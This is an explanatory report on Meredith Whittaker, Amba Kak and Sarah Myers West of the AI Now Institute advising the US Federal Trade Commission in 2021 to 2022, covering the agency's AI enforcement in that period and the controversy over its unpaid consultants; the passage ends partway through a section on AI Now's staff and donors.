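# AI Now Institute leaders as advisers to the US Federal Trade Commission, 2021 to 2022

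## Who were the advisers, and what were they appointed to do?

In November 2021 Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), appointed Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute to advise the agency on artificial intelligence. They came from New York University, where AI Now studied the social effects of AI and the industry behind it. All three left the FTC during 2022. Whittaker became president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, and Kak and West took over the leadership of AI Now. Their work at the FTC is relevant to a later dispute over the agency's use of unpaid outside consultants and to AI Now's later focus on antitrust, the law against monopoly and collusion.

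### The agency and its chair

The FTC dates from 1915, the year after Congress passed the Federal Trade Commission Act. In its *Strategic Plan for Fiscal Years 2022 to 2026*, the FTC said it enforces or administers more than 70 laws. It promotes competition and protects the public from what *§ 0.1 The Commission*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), calls "unfair and deceptive acts and practices" in advertising and marketing. It can therefore examine a company's AI product for how the company treats its customers or its rivals.

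Five commissioners head the agency. The president appoints them to seven-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. In 2021 a president could remove a commissioner only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection on 29 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The FTC was therefore more independent of the White House under Khan than it is now.

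The chair has wide power over the staff and much less over the agency's legal decisions. *Reorganization Plan No. 8 of 1950* transferred from the Commission as a whole to its chair the power to appoint and supervise staff, distribute work among them, and spend the agency's funds. The chair must still follow the Commission's general policies and needs its approval to appoint the heads of major units, and the commissioners together divide the budget among the main programmes. Advisers do not head units, so under the plan Khan could hire them without a vote. Under the agency's rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the chair "participates with other Commissioners in all Commission decisions". An adviser could help shape what Khan proposed and how the staff worked, but a new rule also needed the votes of other commissioners.

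President Joe Biden made Khan chair on 15 June 2021, the day the Senate confirmed her as a commissioner by 69 votes to 28. She was 32. McLaughlin and Wingrove (2021) reported the news under the headline *Big Tech antagonist Lina Khan to be named FTC Chair*, which fairly reflects her reputation at the time. That reputation rested largely on "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", a 2017 article she wrote as a law student. The article argued that American antitrust law, with its focus on consumer prices, could not account for the harm that a platform such as Amazon does to competition. She had since worked for a House subcommittee on its investigation of digital markets. The goals she set out for the FTC in September 2021 included attention to imbalances of power and their effects on marginalised communities, as Android Central reported in *Former Google employee joins the FTC in the fight against Big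 Tech*.

### AI Now in 2021

AI Now also studied those effects. Whittaker and the AI scholar Kate Crawford founded the institute in 2017 after a symposium hosted by the White House. It published annual reports on the social implications of AI and grouped its research under four themes. *AI Now Institute, NYU*, by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, lists them as rights and liberties, labor and automation, bias and inclusion, and safety and critical infrastructure. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, quoted the same four from the institute's website in November 2021, so they were still current when the FTC appointments became known. Competition was not one of the themes, although the institute's researchers had already written about corporate power.

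### The three advisers

Whittaker was the best known of the three. She joined Google in 2006 and stayed for more than a decade. She founded its Open Research Group and co-founded M-Lab, a network that measures internet performance and publishes the data. She still worked at Google when she helped start AI Now. In 2018 she helped organise a walkout of more than 20,000 Google workers over the company's handling of harassment allegations, and she took part in protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that Google then dropped, according to Business Insider's *A former Google employee activist who helped organize a huge walkout* (2021).

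Accounts of Whittaker's exit from Google in July 2019 agree that she and the company were in open conflict but disagree about who was at fault. That spring, she wrote to colleagues that managers had told her to "abandon" her work on AI ethics and her role at AI Now if she wanted to stay, according to the AI Now Institute's *Google walkout organizer leaves company after claims of retaliation*. After news of her FTC post broke, the Washington Free Beacon reported in *FTC Appointee Was Pushed Out of Google for Political Activism* that Google had reprimanded her for insubordination, citing internal company documents. The Free Beacon also dated the walkout to 2019 and attributed it to Google's military work, whereas Business Insider had dated it to 2018 and attributed it to harassment.

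By 2021 Whittaker was AI Now's faculty director and a research professor at New York University. She had testified to Congress twice. In January 2020 she told the House Oversight Committee that bias was not the core problem with facial recognition, warned against relying on technical audits, and called for a halt to the technology's use. When the FTC announced her appointment, it described her work as "critically examining the intersection of technology and policy". It singled out her work on the political economy of AI and of the companies that profit from it, and noted that she had advised the White House, the Federal Communications Commission and the City of New York.

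Kak is a lawyer who trained in India and then studied at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. According to her AI Now Institute biography, she had advised India's telecommunications regulator on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. At Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, she helped develop policy on net neutrality and data privacy. She also worked there on competition, including digital competition rules in France, according to the biographical article *Amba Kak*. She joined AI Now in September 2019 and ran its global policy work. The FTC valued her "comparative global expertise" and listed her recent subjects as algorithmic accountability, meaning ways to hold organisations responsible for what their automated systems do, and the regulation of biometrics such as face and voice recognition.

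West, a research scholar at AI Now, had been there since August 2018. She holds a doctorate from the University of Southern California's Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism. The FTC described her field as "the intersection of technology, labor, and platform accountability" and the history and political economy of the tech industry. She had testified before the New York City Council. Her book *Tracing Code* deals with the origins of commercial surveillance, the FTC's term under Khan for the business of collecting and profiting from information about people.

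The three advisers knew how technology companies work and how their products affect people, and Kak also had experience with regulation outside the United States. The FTC's biographies listed no antitrust cases or training in economics for any of them.

### The appointments of November 2021

News of the first appointment leaked on 1 November, when Josh Sisco of The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, that the FTC was expected to hire Whittaker full time as a policy adviser on AI. Sisco took the move as a sign that the agency would look harder at how Google and other companies put AI into their products, and connected it to research on discriminatory systems, such as those that show advertisements for well-paid jobs only to white men. He also reported that Whittaker was undergoing a background check, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

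Two days later, Whittaker confirmed on Twitter that she would join the FTC as a senior adviser on AI, writing "Thrilled to confirm the rumors". Press coverage that week was mostly about her and Google. Capacity's *Google faces dual Washington challenge as activist joins FTC* (2021) presented her and Khan as two critics of the company who would now work at the same agency.

The official announcement followed on Friday 19 November, when Khan named five people, including the three from AI Now. Retail Consumer Products Law (2021), a site that tracks regulation, listed them as "new appointments in agency leadership positions". That phrase overstates the advisers' formal standing, because the FTC placed all five in its Office of Policy Planning and gave none of the three from AI Now a unit to run or the power to make decisions.

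That office helps the Commission develop long-range policy on competition and consumer protection. According to the FTC, it also advises staff on cases that raise new or complex questions. It runs public workshops, writes reports, and sends the agency's views to state legislatures, courts and other federal bodies. The FTC separately announced that Khan had appointed Elizabeth Wilkins as its director. The office suited people appointed to advise on a technology that affected both competition and consumer protection.

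The three joined what the FTC called "an informal AI Strategy Group". Its members were to work with the agency's chief technology officer, technologists and policy experts across the FTC to provide "insight and advice on emerging technology issues". Stephanie Nguyen had been acting chief technologist since October, according to the FTC's later notice of her permanent appointment. In the announcement, the agency did not name a head for the group or set it any tasks or deadlines.

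The fourth member of the AI group was Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, who became Senior Advisor on Technology to the Chair. He was an expert on data protection law and on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post. John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University who was not part of the AI group, became Chief Economist to the Chair. He had published widely on antitrust and had worked at the FTC before. Khan assigned him to work with the agency's competition economists and lawyers on a new approach to merger review. Formally, then, Kwoka covered competition policy and the three AI Now researchers covered emerging technology. They could still have talked to each other, but crediting the three with the FTC's work on mergers requires evidence beyond their job descriptions.

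| Person | Previous post | Title in the FTC's current text |
|---|---|---|
| Meredith Whittaker | Faculty director, AI Now | Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence to the Chair |
| Amba Kak | Director of global policy, AI Now | Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence |
| Sarah Myers West | Research scholar, AI Now | Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence |
| Olivier Sylvain | Professor of law, Fordham | Senior Advisor on Technology to the Chair |
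| John Kwoka | Professor, Northeastern | Chief Economist to the Chair |

The announcement on the FTC's website now lists West as "a Senior Advisor", but the copy on PYMNTS, which otherwise matches, lists her as "an Advisor". The most likely explanation is that the FTC corrected or upgraded the title after publication. The trade site ExecutiveGov, in its report of the announcement, already described all three as the chair's senior advisers on AI, although in both versions only Whittaker's title includes the words "to the Chair". The Free Beacon reported that Whittaker answered directly to Khan.

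Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) described the appointments as a likely sign of more regulatory attention to technologies such as facial recognition. Alvaro Bedoya, whom Biden had nominated as a commissioner, was an expert in the same field. The FTC later told Congress that these were its first advisers on AI. It already employed technologists, and the announcement paired the new advisers with them, so only having people assigned solely to AI was new.

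Khan said in the announcement that enforcement and policy work had to keep pace with "new market realities". The FTC did not mention hours or pay. The Information had expected Whittaker to be hired full-time. A dispute later arose over the terms on which Khan's outside advisers served, some of them unpaid.

### Departures and later posts

Whittaker's departure is the easiest to date. On 6 September 2022 she announced in *A Message from Signal's New President* (2022) that she would become Signal's president, a new post, on 12 September. She had been on Signal's board since 2020. At about the same time, she said that her term at the FTC had ended. Her last day there is not public, but she left within ten months of the official announcement.

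Only the year in which Kak's term ended is documented. AI Now states that she completed it in 2022, so it could have lasted anywhere from six weeks to a little over thirteen months. InfluenceWatch, a site critical of the institute, says she became its co-executive director in September 2022, which would fit a departure by the end of the summer but does not prove it. West also left during 2022, but the month is not documented either. IAPP's *Sarah Myers West*, a biography from the period when she was AI Now's managing director, mentions only that she "recently served a term" at the agency. InfluenceWatch lists her as co-executive director from August 2018, but that must be the date she joined the institute, since she was a research scholar there when the FTC appointed her.

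The AI Now Institute says it left New York University and has operated as an independent organisation since mid-2022. It takes no money from corporate donors and relies on foundations for funding. The institute describes the FTC's invitation to its leadership as "an honor that recognized the significance of the organization's work".

As of late 2026, Kak and West are co-executive directors of AI Now, and Whittaker is its chief adviser. West testified before the Senate Banking Committee as co-executive director in June 2026. Whittaker remains president of Signal, and she and Kak both sit on the Signal Foundation's board. Kak also chairs the steering council of the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, and she served on the transition team of Zohran Mamdani, who was elected mayor of New York in 2025. Khan, who left the FTC in January 2025, co-chaired that transition and has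 headed the city's Economic Development Corporation since July 2026.

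## What did the FTC do about AI in those months, and what part did the advisers play?

Within nine months of announcing the advisers' appointments, the FTC made a company destroy algorithms it had built with children's data, sent Congress a sceptical report on using AI against harmful online content, and opened a rulemaking on commercial surveillance. The report to Congress names Kak and West in its acknowledgements. The only evidence linking the advisers to the other two actions is the timing.

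### How the agency acted without an AI law

Congress had not passed a general law on AI for the FTC to enforce, so the agency relied on laws that apply to all kinds of business. The most important is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, including those that involve AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

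The FTC usually applies them by bringing a case against one company. Staff investigate, the commissioners vote on a complaint, and most companies then negotiate a settlement. The settlement takes the form of an order, and a company that later breaks it faces fines. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 alone. It can seek fines for a first breach of a rule, as the National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Initiates Privacy Rulemaking to Curb Commercial Surveillance* explained, and a rule covers many companies at once. But the agency had handled consumers' data mainly case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FTC Considers Adopting Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rules* (2022). The FTC also publishes reports and staff guidance, which do not bind companies but show how it interprets the law.

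FTC staff published guidance on biased algorithms in April 2021, two months before Khan became chair and seven months before the advisers arrived. They relied on three laws, which the National Law Review summarised later that year. Staff wrote that Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits the sale or use of racially biased algorithms. The Fair Credit Reporting Act can apply when a company uses an algorithm to deny people work, housing, credit or insurance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to use a biased algorithm that leads to discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age or receipt of public assistance.

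The National Law Review article questioned how serious the problem was. It cited a federal test in which Clearview AI's facial recognition algorithm was 99% accurate for all demographic groups. That result has little bearing on software for lending or hiring. The article also presented the November appointments as a follow-up to the guidance. The dates fit that account, since the FTC already had a legal theory about biased algorithms when it brought in people who had studied them.

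### Algorithm deletion before the advisers arrived

The FTC's most distinctive AI remedy, algorithm deletion, also predates the appointments. It requires a company to destroy improperly obtained data and the models built with it. The agency has used it since 2019, including in its case against Cambridge Analytica, the political data firm, according to CyberScoop.

The FTC extended the remedy to facial recognition in its case against Everalbum, the developer of a photo app called Ever. Everalbum told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. According to the complaint that the FTC announced in January 2021, the company then activated the feature automatically, with no way to turn it off, for all mobile app users outside three US states and the European Union. It also promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated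 their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. According to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the company meanwhile used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology, which it marketed to businesses under a different name.

The settlement, which became final in May 2021, required Everalbum to get users' express consent before using facial recognition on their pictures. The FTC said the company also had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with the photos and videos users had uploaded.

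Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this "an important course correction", because the agency had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep the technology they had gained from it, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint*. His examples included Facebook and YouTube. In a statement quoted in Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, he wrote that Everalbum, by contrast, had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Another commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, supported the remedy. Khan had once been Chopra's legal adviser, so she could easily have learned of the idea without AI Now.

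### The WW/Kurbo settlement

The first algorithm deletion during the advisers' time at the FTC came in a case about children. On 16 February 2022, the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, sued WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo in federal court in California. The two agencies announced a settlement on 4 March.

Kurbo marketed its weight loss app for children as young as eight. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a service aimed at children under 13 must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects a child's personal information. The FTC alleged that the companies had collected this information, some of it about health, without parents' permission. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the agency cited the app's marketing, games, simple design and app store reviews by users under 13 as evidence that it was aimed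 at children. Children could easily evade the age check at sign-up, and hundreds later changed their recorded age to under 13, as the National Law Review's *FTC Settles Children's Privacy Case with WW (formerly Weight Watchers)* reported. The FTC said that even when a parent set up the account, Kurbo did not explain what it collected or get proper consent.

The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete the personal information they had collected illegally. They also had to destroy what the order called "affected work product", which included any models or algorithms developed with that data, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explained. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, the FTC had not imposed this remedy in a COPPA case before.

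Having to destroy a program hurts a company more than having to delete data. Suppose a company trains a program to recommend diet plans, using the records of 100,000 children. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its recommendations fit the records. The company can then delete every record and the program will work as well as before, so an order to delete only the data leaves the company with the valuable part. If it must also destroy the program, it loses the engineering and computing it put into training. It has to start again with data it may lawfully use, and it may have nothing to sell in the meantime.

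The company can lose even more if it mixed the children's records with lawfully collected ones. The WW order applied to models built even partly with the children's data, so a small share of unlawfully collected data could force the company to delete a large model. Removing the influence of particular records from a trained model is hard, so retraining without them is often the only sure way to comply.

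Kurbo executive Michael Colosi said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing. He told NutritionInsight that Kurbo had never targeted children with advertising or sold their data (*Weight watching for children*, 2022). Those denials do not address the central allegation that Kurbo collected children's data without their parents' consent.

The advisers are connected with the case only by timing. The Justice Department went to court less than three months after the FTC announced their appointments, and the investigation had almost certainly begun before they arrived. In 2023 West defended algorithm deletion to CyberScoop, though she did not claim to have shaped its use. She said it "gets to the core of what is a common practice in the tech industry", namely using large amounts of data for purposes other than the original one. The FTC continued to use the remedy after she left. Its list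 of such cases includes the software company Avast, the education company Edmodo, and Amazon's Alexa and Ring, as well as Kurbo.

### The June 2022 report to Congress

The best evidence of the advisers' work is in *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, which the FTC sent to Congress on 16 June 2022. Congress had directed the agency in 2021 to examine how AI could help identify, remove or otherwise deal with harmful online content. PYMNTS reported that the listed harms included fraud, fake reviews, bots, illegal drug sales, sexual exploitation, hate crimes, cyberstalking and disinformation campaigns aimed at elections. The FTC pointed out that some of these were outside its jurisdiction.

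Congress had asked the FTC what AI could do, and much of the agency's answer described AI's limits. The FTC advised governments, platforms and others to use "great caution" before requiring automated tools or relying on them heavily. It called the tools "largely rudimentary" and said that in some cases they might never be a suitable alternative to human judgment.

The FTC's reasons were partly technical. A system learns to recognise harmful posts from examples, and if the examples are inaccurate or unrepresentative, it will miss some harmful posts and flag harmless ones. Flaws in the algorithm's design can have the same effect. The FTC was also concerned that using such tools on a large scale could discriminate against some groups, censor legitimate speech, and give companies a reason to collect still more information about their users.

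The FTC discouraged Congress from requiring platforms to use AI. Platforms were already using it, so the agency suggested that lawmakers develop legal frameworks to keep the tools from causing further harm. It also recommended more transparency and accountability, including access for outside researchers, because lawmakers could not easily design a remedy for problems that platforms kept hidden. The agency accepted that there might be too much harmful content for people to review, but its alternatives were mostly ways to learn more about the problem.

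The commissioners approved the report 4 to 1. Republican Noah Phillips dissented, objecting that the agency had not consulted outside experts as Congress had asked, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms* (2022). In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation* (2022), Khan praised staff for "extensive interviews with stakeholders, including government partners". Both statements could be true if staff mainly interviewed officials and companies rather than independent specialists.

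The report's acknowledgements name Kak and West, who had been outside experts seven months earlier, but not Whittaker. The acknowledgements identify Michael Atleson, a lawyer in the FTC's consumer protection bureau, as the drafter, and Khan also thanked him as the main author. Kak and West are therefore credited as contributors to someone else's text, with no indication of which passages or ideas came from them.

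The report's scepticism is close to AI Now's. Whittaker had warned Congress in 2020 against relying on technical audits of facial recognition, and the institute had long studied the social effects of automated systems. However, Atleson and his division did the main research, and four commissioners endorsed the result. Doubts about automated content moderation were also common among researchers and civil liberties groups well before 2022. The similarity makes it plausible that Kak and West contributed substantially, but it does not show how much they contributed.

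Khan came closest to crediting the advisers as a group. In the same remarks, she said she was "thrilled" that the agency had built up its "group of technologists and researchers who specialize in AI". This is a general claim by a participant, and she did not name any of the three advisers or connect the group with any part of the report.

### The commercial surveillance notice

On 11 August 2022 the FTC took its first formal step towards rules on commercial surveillance. Gans and Hausknecht (2022), in *FTC Launches Commercial Surveillance Rulemaking*, described the rulemaking as one of the most ambitious in the agency's history. The vote was 3 to 2 along party lines, and they contrasted this with Congress, where members of both parties were working on a privacy bill.

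The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks the public whether rules are needed and what they might contain, without proposing any. It contained 95 questions, many of them about children, consent and data security. In a group of questions on automated decisions, the FTC asked how common algorithmic errors are, whether companies should have to take particular steps to prevent them, and whether it should restrict some systems altogether. In another group, it asked how to measure discrimination when an algorithm uses neutral-looking data that stand in for race or sex, and whether to limit systems that produce discriminatory results regardless of the data behind them.

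These questions went further than the April 2021 guidance, in which staff explained how existing law might apply to a biased algorithm after the fact. A rule could have set requirements for companies to meet before they used an algorithm, with fines for a first violation.

The FTC held a public forum and took comments until 21 November 2022, a date given in ZwillGen's *FTC Raises Prospect of Future Consumer Data Regulations* (2022). To go further, it would have had to publish a proposed rule, allow comments and hearings on it, and vote again. It published no proposed rule under Khan, who left in January 2025.

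The notice covered subjects on which all three advisers had worked. West was writing about the origins of commercial surveillance, and Kak specialised in algorithmic accountability. Colleagues drafting the notice's questions may well have asked for their views, but no document or participant's statement confirms it. The months in which Kak and West left are not public, so they may have gone before the vote. The available evidence therefore shows, at most, that the notice coincided with the advisers' time at the agency.

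### The web posts of 2023

Two FTC web posts from 2023 sometimes come up in accounts of this period because they thank Varoon Mathur and Rashida Richardson, who had worked at AI Now. Neither post names Whittaker, Kak or West.

In a February 2023 post, the FTC announced a permanent Office of Technology under its chief technologist. According to the post, the agency could no longer "rely solely on a case-by-case approach to engaging experts" and was hiring specialists in fields including AI and machine learning. Mathur and Richardson are listed among the colleagues who reviewed or otherwise helped with the text, which also cites an article by Richardson on automated decision systems. The post's general thanks to "current and alumni FTC technologists" might cover the three advisers, but the phrase is too vague to count as a credit.

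The other post, from June 2023, was about competition in generative AI. The FTC thanked 15 contributors, including Mathur. In a March 2023 post on cloud computing, it thanked 11 staff members, none of them from the AI Now group. The three advisers' absence from these lists is unsurprising, since they had all left by the end of 2022. They may have done some groundwork, but the posts are not evidence of it. The credits do show that AI Now's links with the agency were wider than the three appointments and lasted longer.

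### The agenda since January 2025

By the end of Khan's term, the FTC had a long record on AI. A list of this work, dated 17 January 2025, includes a law enforcement sweep against AI-powered fraud, a competition for ways to protect people from voice cloning, and support for a court case over price-fixing by algorithm (FTC, 2025). Donald Trump returned to the presidency three days later, and the agency's new leaders have since dropped parts of this programme and kept others.

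At least three posts on AI by Khan's staff disappeared from the FTC's website in 2025, according to Gizmodo, which cited reporting by Wired. In one, staff had set out the benefits of AI models that anyone can download and examine. Another was called "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI". Common Dreams reported that the agency gave no explanation.

In December 2025, the new Commission made a reversal with more legal weight, setting aside an order that the FTC had imposed on Rytr under Khan. The FTC had issued the order because people could use Rytr's AI writing tool to produce and post fake customer reviews. According to Hogan Lovells, the new Commission found little or no evidence that the tool had injured consumers, and held that a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is not unlawful in itself. Mondaq reported that the Commission quoted the chairman's earlier dissent, which warned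 that the order risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

Holland & Knight (2026) reviewed the FTC's recent actions and found that it still brings cases against companies that make false statements about what their AI products can do. These cases fall under the deception half of Section 5, on which the parties disagreed little. The agency has become more reluctant to treat a product as unlawful on the basis of what its users might do.

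The future of algorithm deletion as a remedy is also in doubt. In March 2026, according to Law360, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures" and that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem", though he did not rule deletion out. The same day, the agency announced a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group agreed to stop allegedly deceptive uses of data.

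Congress has given the FTC a specific duty concerning AI, which is to enforce the Take It Down Act. Since May 2026, the law has required websites to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a person reporting them, and the FTC can act against those that do not. Meador called this a top priority but hoped that the agency would "never have to enforce it", CyberScoop reported. CyberScoop thought an early confrontation with companies such as xAI was possible, because people were still using xAI's Grok tool to make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. The law relies on complaints and does not require the automated detection that the agency warned about in 2022, but large websites may well use it to meet the deadline.

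## Was it proper for the FTC to use outside advisers in this way?

Federal law allowed the FTC to use unpaid outside advisers. In August 2022 its inspector general, who audits the agency from within, found that the FTC lacked adequate controls on what these advisers did and how it chose them. Neither finding concerned misconduct by an adviser. Republicans in Congress accused Khan of letting activists with conflicts of interest shape policy.

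### What the law allows

Section 3109 of title 5 of the US Code lets agencies appoint experts and consultants for temporary or occasional work. A consultant gives advice based on broad knowledge or experience, while an expert has unusual skill in a particular field. The FTC explained in a letter from Khan to eight Republican senators that either can work unpaid if they waive pay in advance and in writing. People appointed under this law are federal employees, so federal ethics laws apply to them.

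These advisers may not manage staff, make final policy decisions or do the work of regular employees, and an agency may not use them to cover staff shortages. But an expert may lead a team on the project the agency hired them for.

Under the limits, only regular officials may perform "inherently governmental functions", such as deciding the content of regulations. To distinguish advice from these functions, Khan cited White House budget office guidance written for contractors and applied the same test to the advisers. Under that test, an outsider may develop options and recommend one, as long as an official can overrule the choice. But the outsider's work must not be so extensive, or so close to the agency's final product, that officials no longer really decide.

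Suppose an adviser writes a memo on three ways to regulate facial recognition and recommends the strictest. The commissioners can still choose another, so the adviser has only given advice. But if the adviser drafts the whole rule and the commissioners approve it without considering alternatives, the adviser has in practice made the decision.

The senators also relied on federal purchasing rules, which bar agencies from using contracts for inherently governmental functions. Those rules are a poor fit for people an agency appoints as employees, but that matters little here because the FTC's own manual bars experts and consultants from policy or decision-making work that is the direct responsibility of officials.

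### Who served without pay

The dispute was about unpaid advisers, and probably only two of the three from AI Now were unpaid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, asked the FTC for records identifying all unpaid experts and consultants since 20 January 2021. It published the agency's response as five files, without a summary of the people listed in them.

Other evidence suggests that Kak and West were unpaid. Khan told the senators that the FTC had amended the description of duties for every unpaid consultant and expert on its list. The descriptions it amended in August 2022 included Kak's and West's, according to Fox News' *Biden admin agency quietly leaned on Soros and other billionaire-backed groups*.

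Whittaker's post was more likely paid. The Information had expected the FTC to hire her full time, and Fox News reported no amendment to her job description. Khan told the senators that two of the unpaid consultants, John Kwoka and Spencer Waller, had served as advisers to the chair. Whittaker's title included that role, so Khan would probably have named her too if she had been unpaid. This evidence is not conclusive, but if Whittaker received a salary, the audit and much of the criticism that followed do not apply to her.

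### The inspector general's audit

The FTC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the FTC's Unpaid Consultant and Expert Program*, dated 1 August 2022, covered the whole agency and examined whether it hired and oversaw unpaid consultants and experts in line with federal and agency requirements.

The inspector general, Andrew Katsaros, summarised the results in the FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022). His office found that the programme lacked "a comprehensive system of controls". It also found that the FTC identified, recruited and selected people without a uniform process or enough transparency within the agency. It made three recommendations:

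- Document each adviser's scope of work, with guidance on allowed and prohibited activities, and explain it to candidates before they start.
- Give each adviser an individual employment agreement that sets out the role and its restrictions.
- Adopt procedures for identifying which positions the agency needs, and standardise recruitment and selection.

Khan told the senators that the FTC would revise its manual and develop standard procedures to address these points. The federal database of inspector general recommendations now lists the ones on scope of work and employment agreements as closed. The status of the one on recruitment is unclear. An entry filed under *Audit of the FTC's Unpaid Consultant and Expert Program* is marked open, but its text is redacted and it has the same number as the recommendation on scope of work, so it may belong to a different report.

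Critics quoted the audit's warnings about risk. *Beware of Unpaid Consultants In Federal Agencies*, a 2023 opinion article in RealClearMarkets, repeated the inspector general's list of "operational, legal, compliance, security, and reputational risks" and argued that free help often has hidden costs. The warnings were about potential problems, and the inspector general had no "significant problems, abuses and deficiencies" to report to Congress for the six months that included the audit. The inspector general also questioned no spending in the audit, though that means little because the programme's members were unpaid.

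The number of people involved caused some confusion. The FTC had brought in 17 unpaid workers since October 2020, but only nine of them were experts or consultants, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts*. The practice began late in the first Trump administration, and Khan expanded it.

In a letter of 18 August, published by the Office of Senator Lee (2022), the eight senators wrote that the Office of Policy Planning alone had at least 14 unpaid consultants or experts. Khan replied that 14 people there held unpaid positions but only nine were consultants or experts. Three of the others were on loan from other federal agencies, one was a Presidential Management Fellow, and one was on a temporary assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The whole agency may have had more than nine, because Khan's list also included Andrea Matwyshyn,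 a professor of law and engineering who worked in the Bureau of Consumer Protection.

### Republican objections and Khan's replies

When the senators asked whether members of the public could have applied for the positions, Khan said no. Staff had identified subjects on which the FTC lacked expertise and approached people known for it, many of them technologists who specialised in AI and computing. The other commissioners had no part in the hiring, which the 1950 reorganisation plan leaves to the chair. The rules Khan cited did not require her to advertise, but recruiting this way made it easy to pick people who already agreed with her. The inspector general's findings support the critics most directly on this objection.

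The senators were also concerned about how close the advisers were to policymaking. They quoted the inspector general's opinion that several job descriptions used language that "approaches the proximity of a 'policy' function reserved for federal employees only". That language may have been like the wording of Matwyshyn's form, the FTC's *Justification and Approval of Employment of Expert/Consultant*, which gave her "an integral role in the Commission's strategic direction" and had her lead policy research on fraud.

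Khan answered that the advisers gave opinions, that federal managers supervised them, and that only the Commission as a body could set general policy. This is a good answer to the charge that advisers made final decisions, but a weaker one to the concern that officials might simply adopt an adviser's work, which is also improper under the budget office's guidance. The June 2022 report to Congress, the only text known to credit Kak and West, does not fit that concern, because a staff lawyer drafted it and four commissioners approved it.

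Khan confirmed that the advisers had access to any confidential information they needed for their duties. She said they had signed nondisclosure agreements, received annual security training and had to use FTC computers and phones for all agency work. When they left, they had to certify that they had returned any nonpublic documents. These are the ordinary safeguards for FTC staff, but in September 2022 the inspector general's office named the management of records and sensitive information as one of the agency's five top challenges. Its summary did not connect this with the unpaid advisers.

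The harshest accusations were about conflicts of interest. Senator Mike Lee called the consultants "inexcusable conflicts of interest" and complained that far-left activists were steering antitrust enforcement, according to The Washington Times (2022). The newspaper reported that some consultants had come from liberal philanthropic organisations and that three others worked for technology companies that competed with companies under the FTC's jurisdiction.

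In *Questions for the Record*, Khan told Senator Marsha Blackburn that advisers could not take part in particular matters that would directly and predictably affect their own or their employers' financial interests. Advisers had to file financial disclosure reports before starting, and the agency's ethics staff used these to give each of them individual guidance. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well the screening worked. Khan also told the senators that, as far as she knew, nobody at the FTC had contacted the federal Office of Government Ethics about the programme. She saw no reason to, since the audit dealt with personnel management rather than ethics law.

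Those safeguards cover financial interests, which matter most for the advisers from technology companies. They do little about Lee's complaint that the advisers were activists, because a researcher from AI Now could favour stricter rules for technology companies without standing to gain any money from them. Whether an agency should choose advisers with such views is a political question outside the ethics rules Khan described.

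### The amended job descriptions

Fox News reported that the FTC first hired Kak and West for technical and advisory work, and that their job descriptions did not mention enforcement. In August 2022, the FTC added two duties, "supporting Bureau staff on cases and enforcement matters" and working with staff on trends that could lead to enforcement. On its own, this change looks like an expansion of their role.

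The more likely explanation is that the agency was improving its paperwork. The inspector general had just told it to document what its advisers did, and on 18 August the senators asked for copies of the descriptions. Khan said the FTC had amended all of them. Fox News found almost identical wording in the amended description for Erik Martin, an adviser who had worked at the Democracy Fund, which suggests the agency used a standard text. According to Khan, every amended version also stated that the adviser would not determine agency policy, a restriction Fox News did not mention.

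The new wording may still describe real work. Khan told the senators that the advisers' duties included summarising technical research for case teams and directly questioning engineers at companies under investigation. The FTC's form requires a manager to certify that an adviser will be assigned "only the duties described". If Kak and West were already helping with cases before August, their original descriptions were incomplete and their managers had not kept to them. If they were not, the amendments gave them new duties when they had at most a few months left at the agency. The FTC was responsible for the forms in either case.

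### AI Now's staff and donors

The FTC drew heavily on one small institute. Fox News counted five people from AI Now who had advised the agency: Whittaker, Kak, West, Alejandro Calcaño and Varoon Mathur. It did not include Rashida Richardson, AI Now's former policy director, although the FTC thanked her for help with a web post in February 2023.

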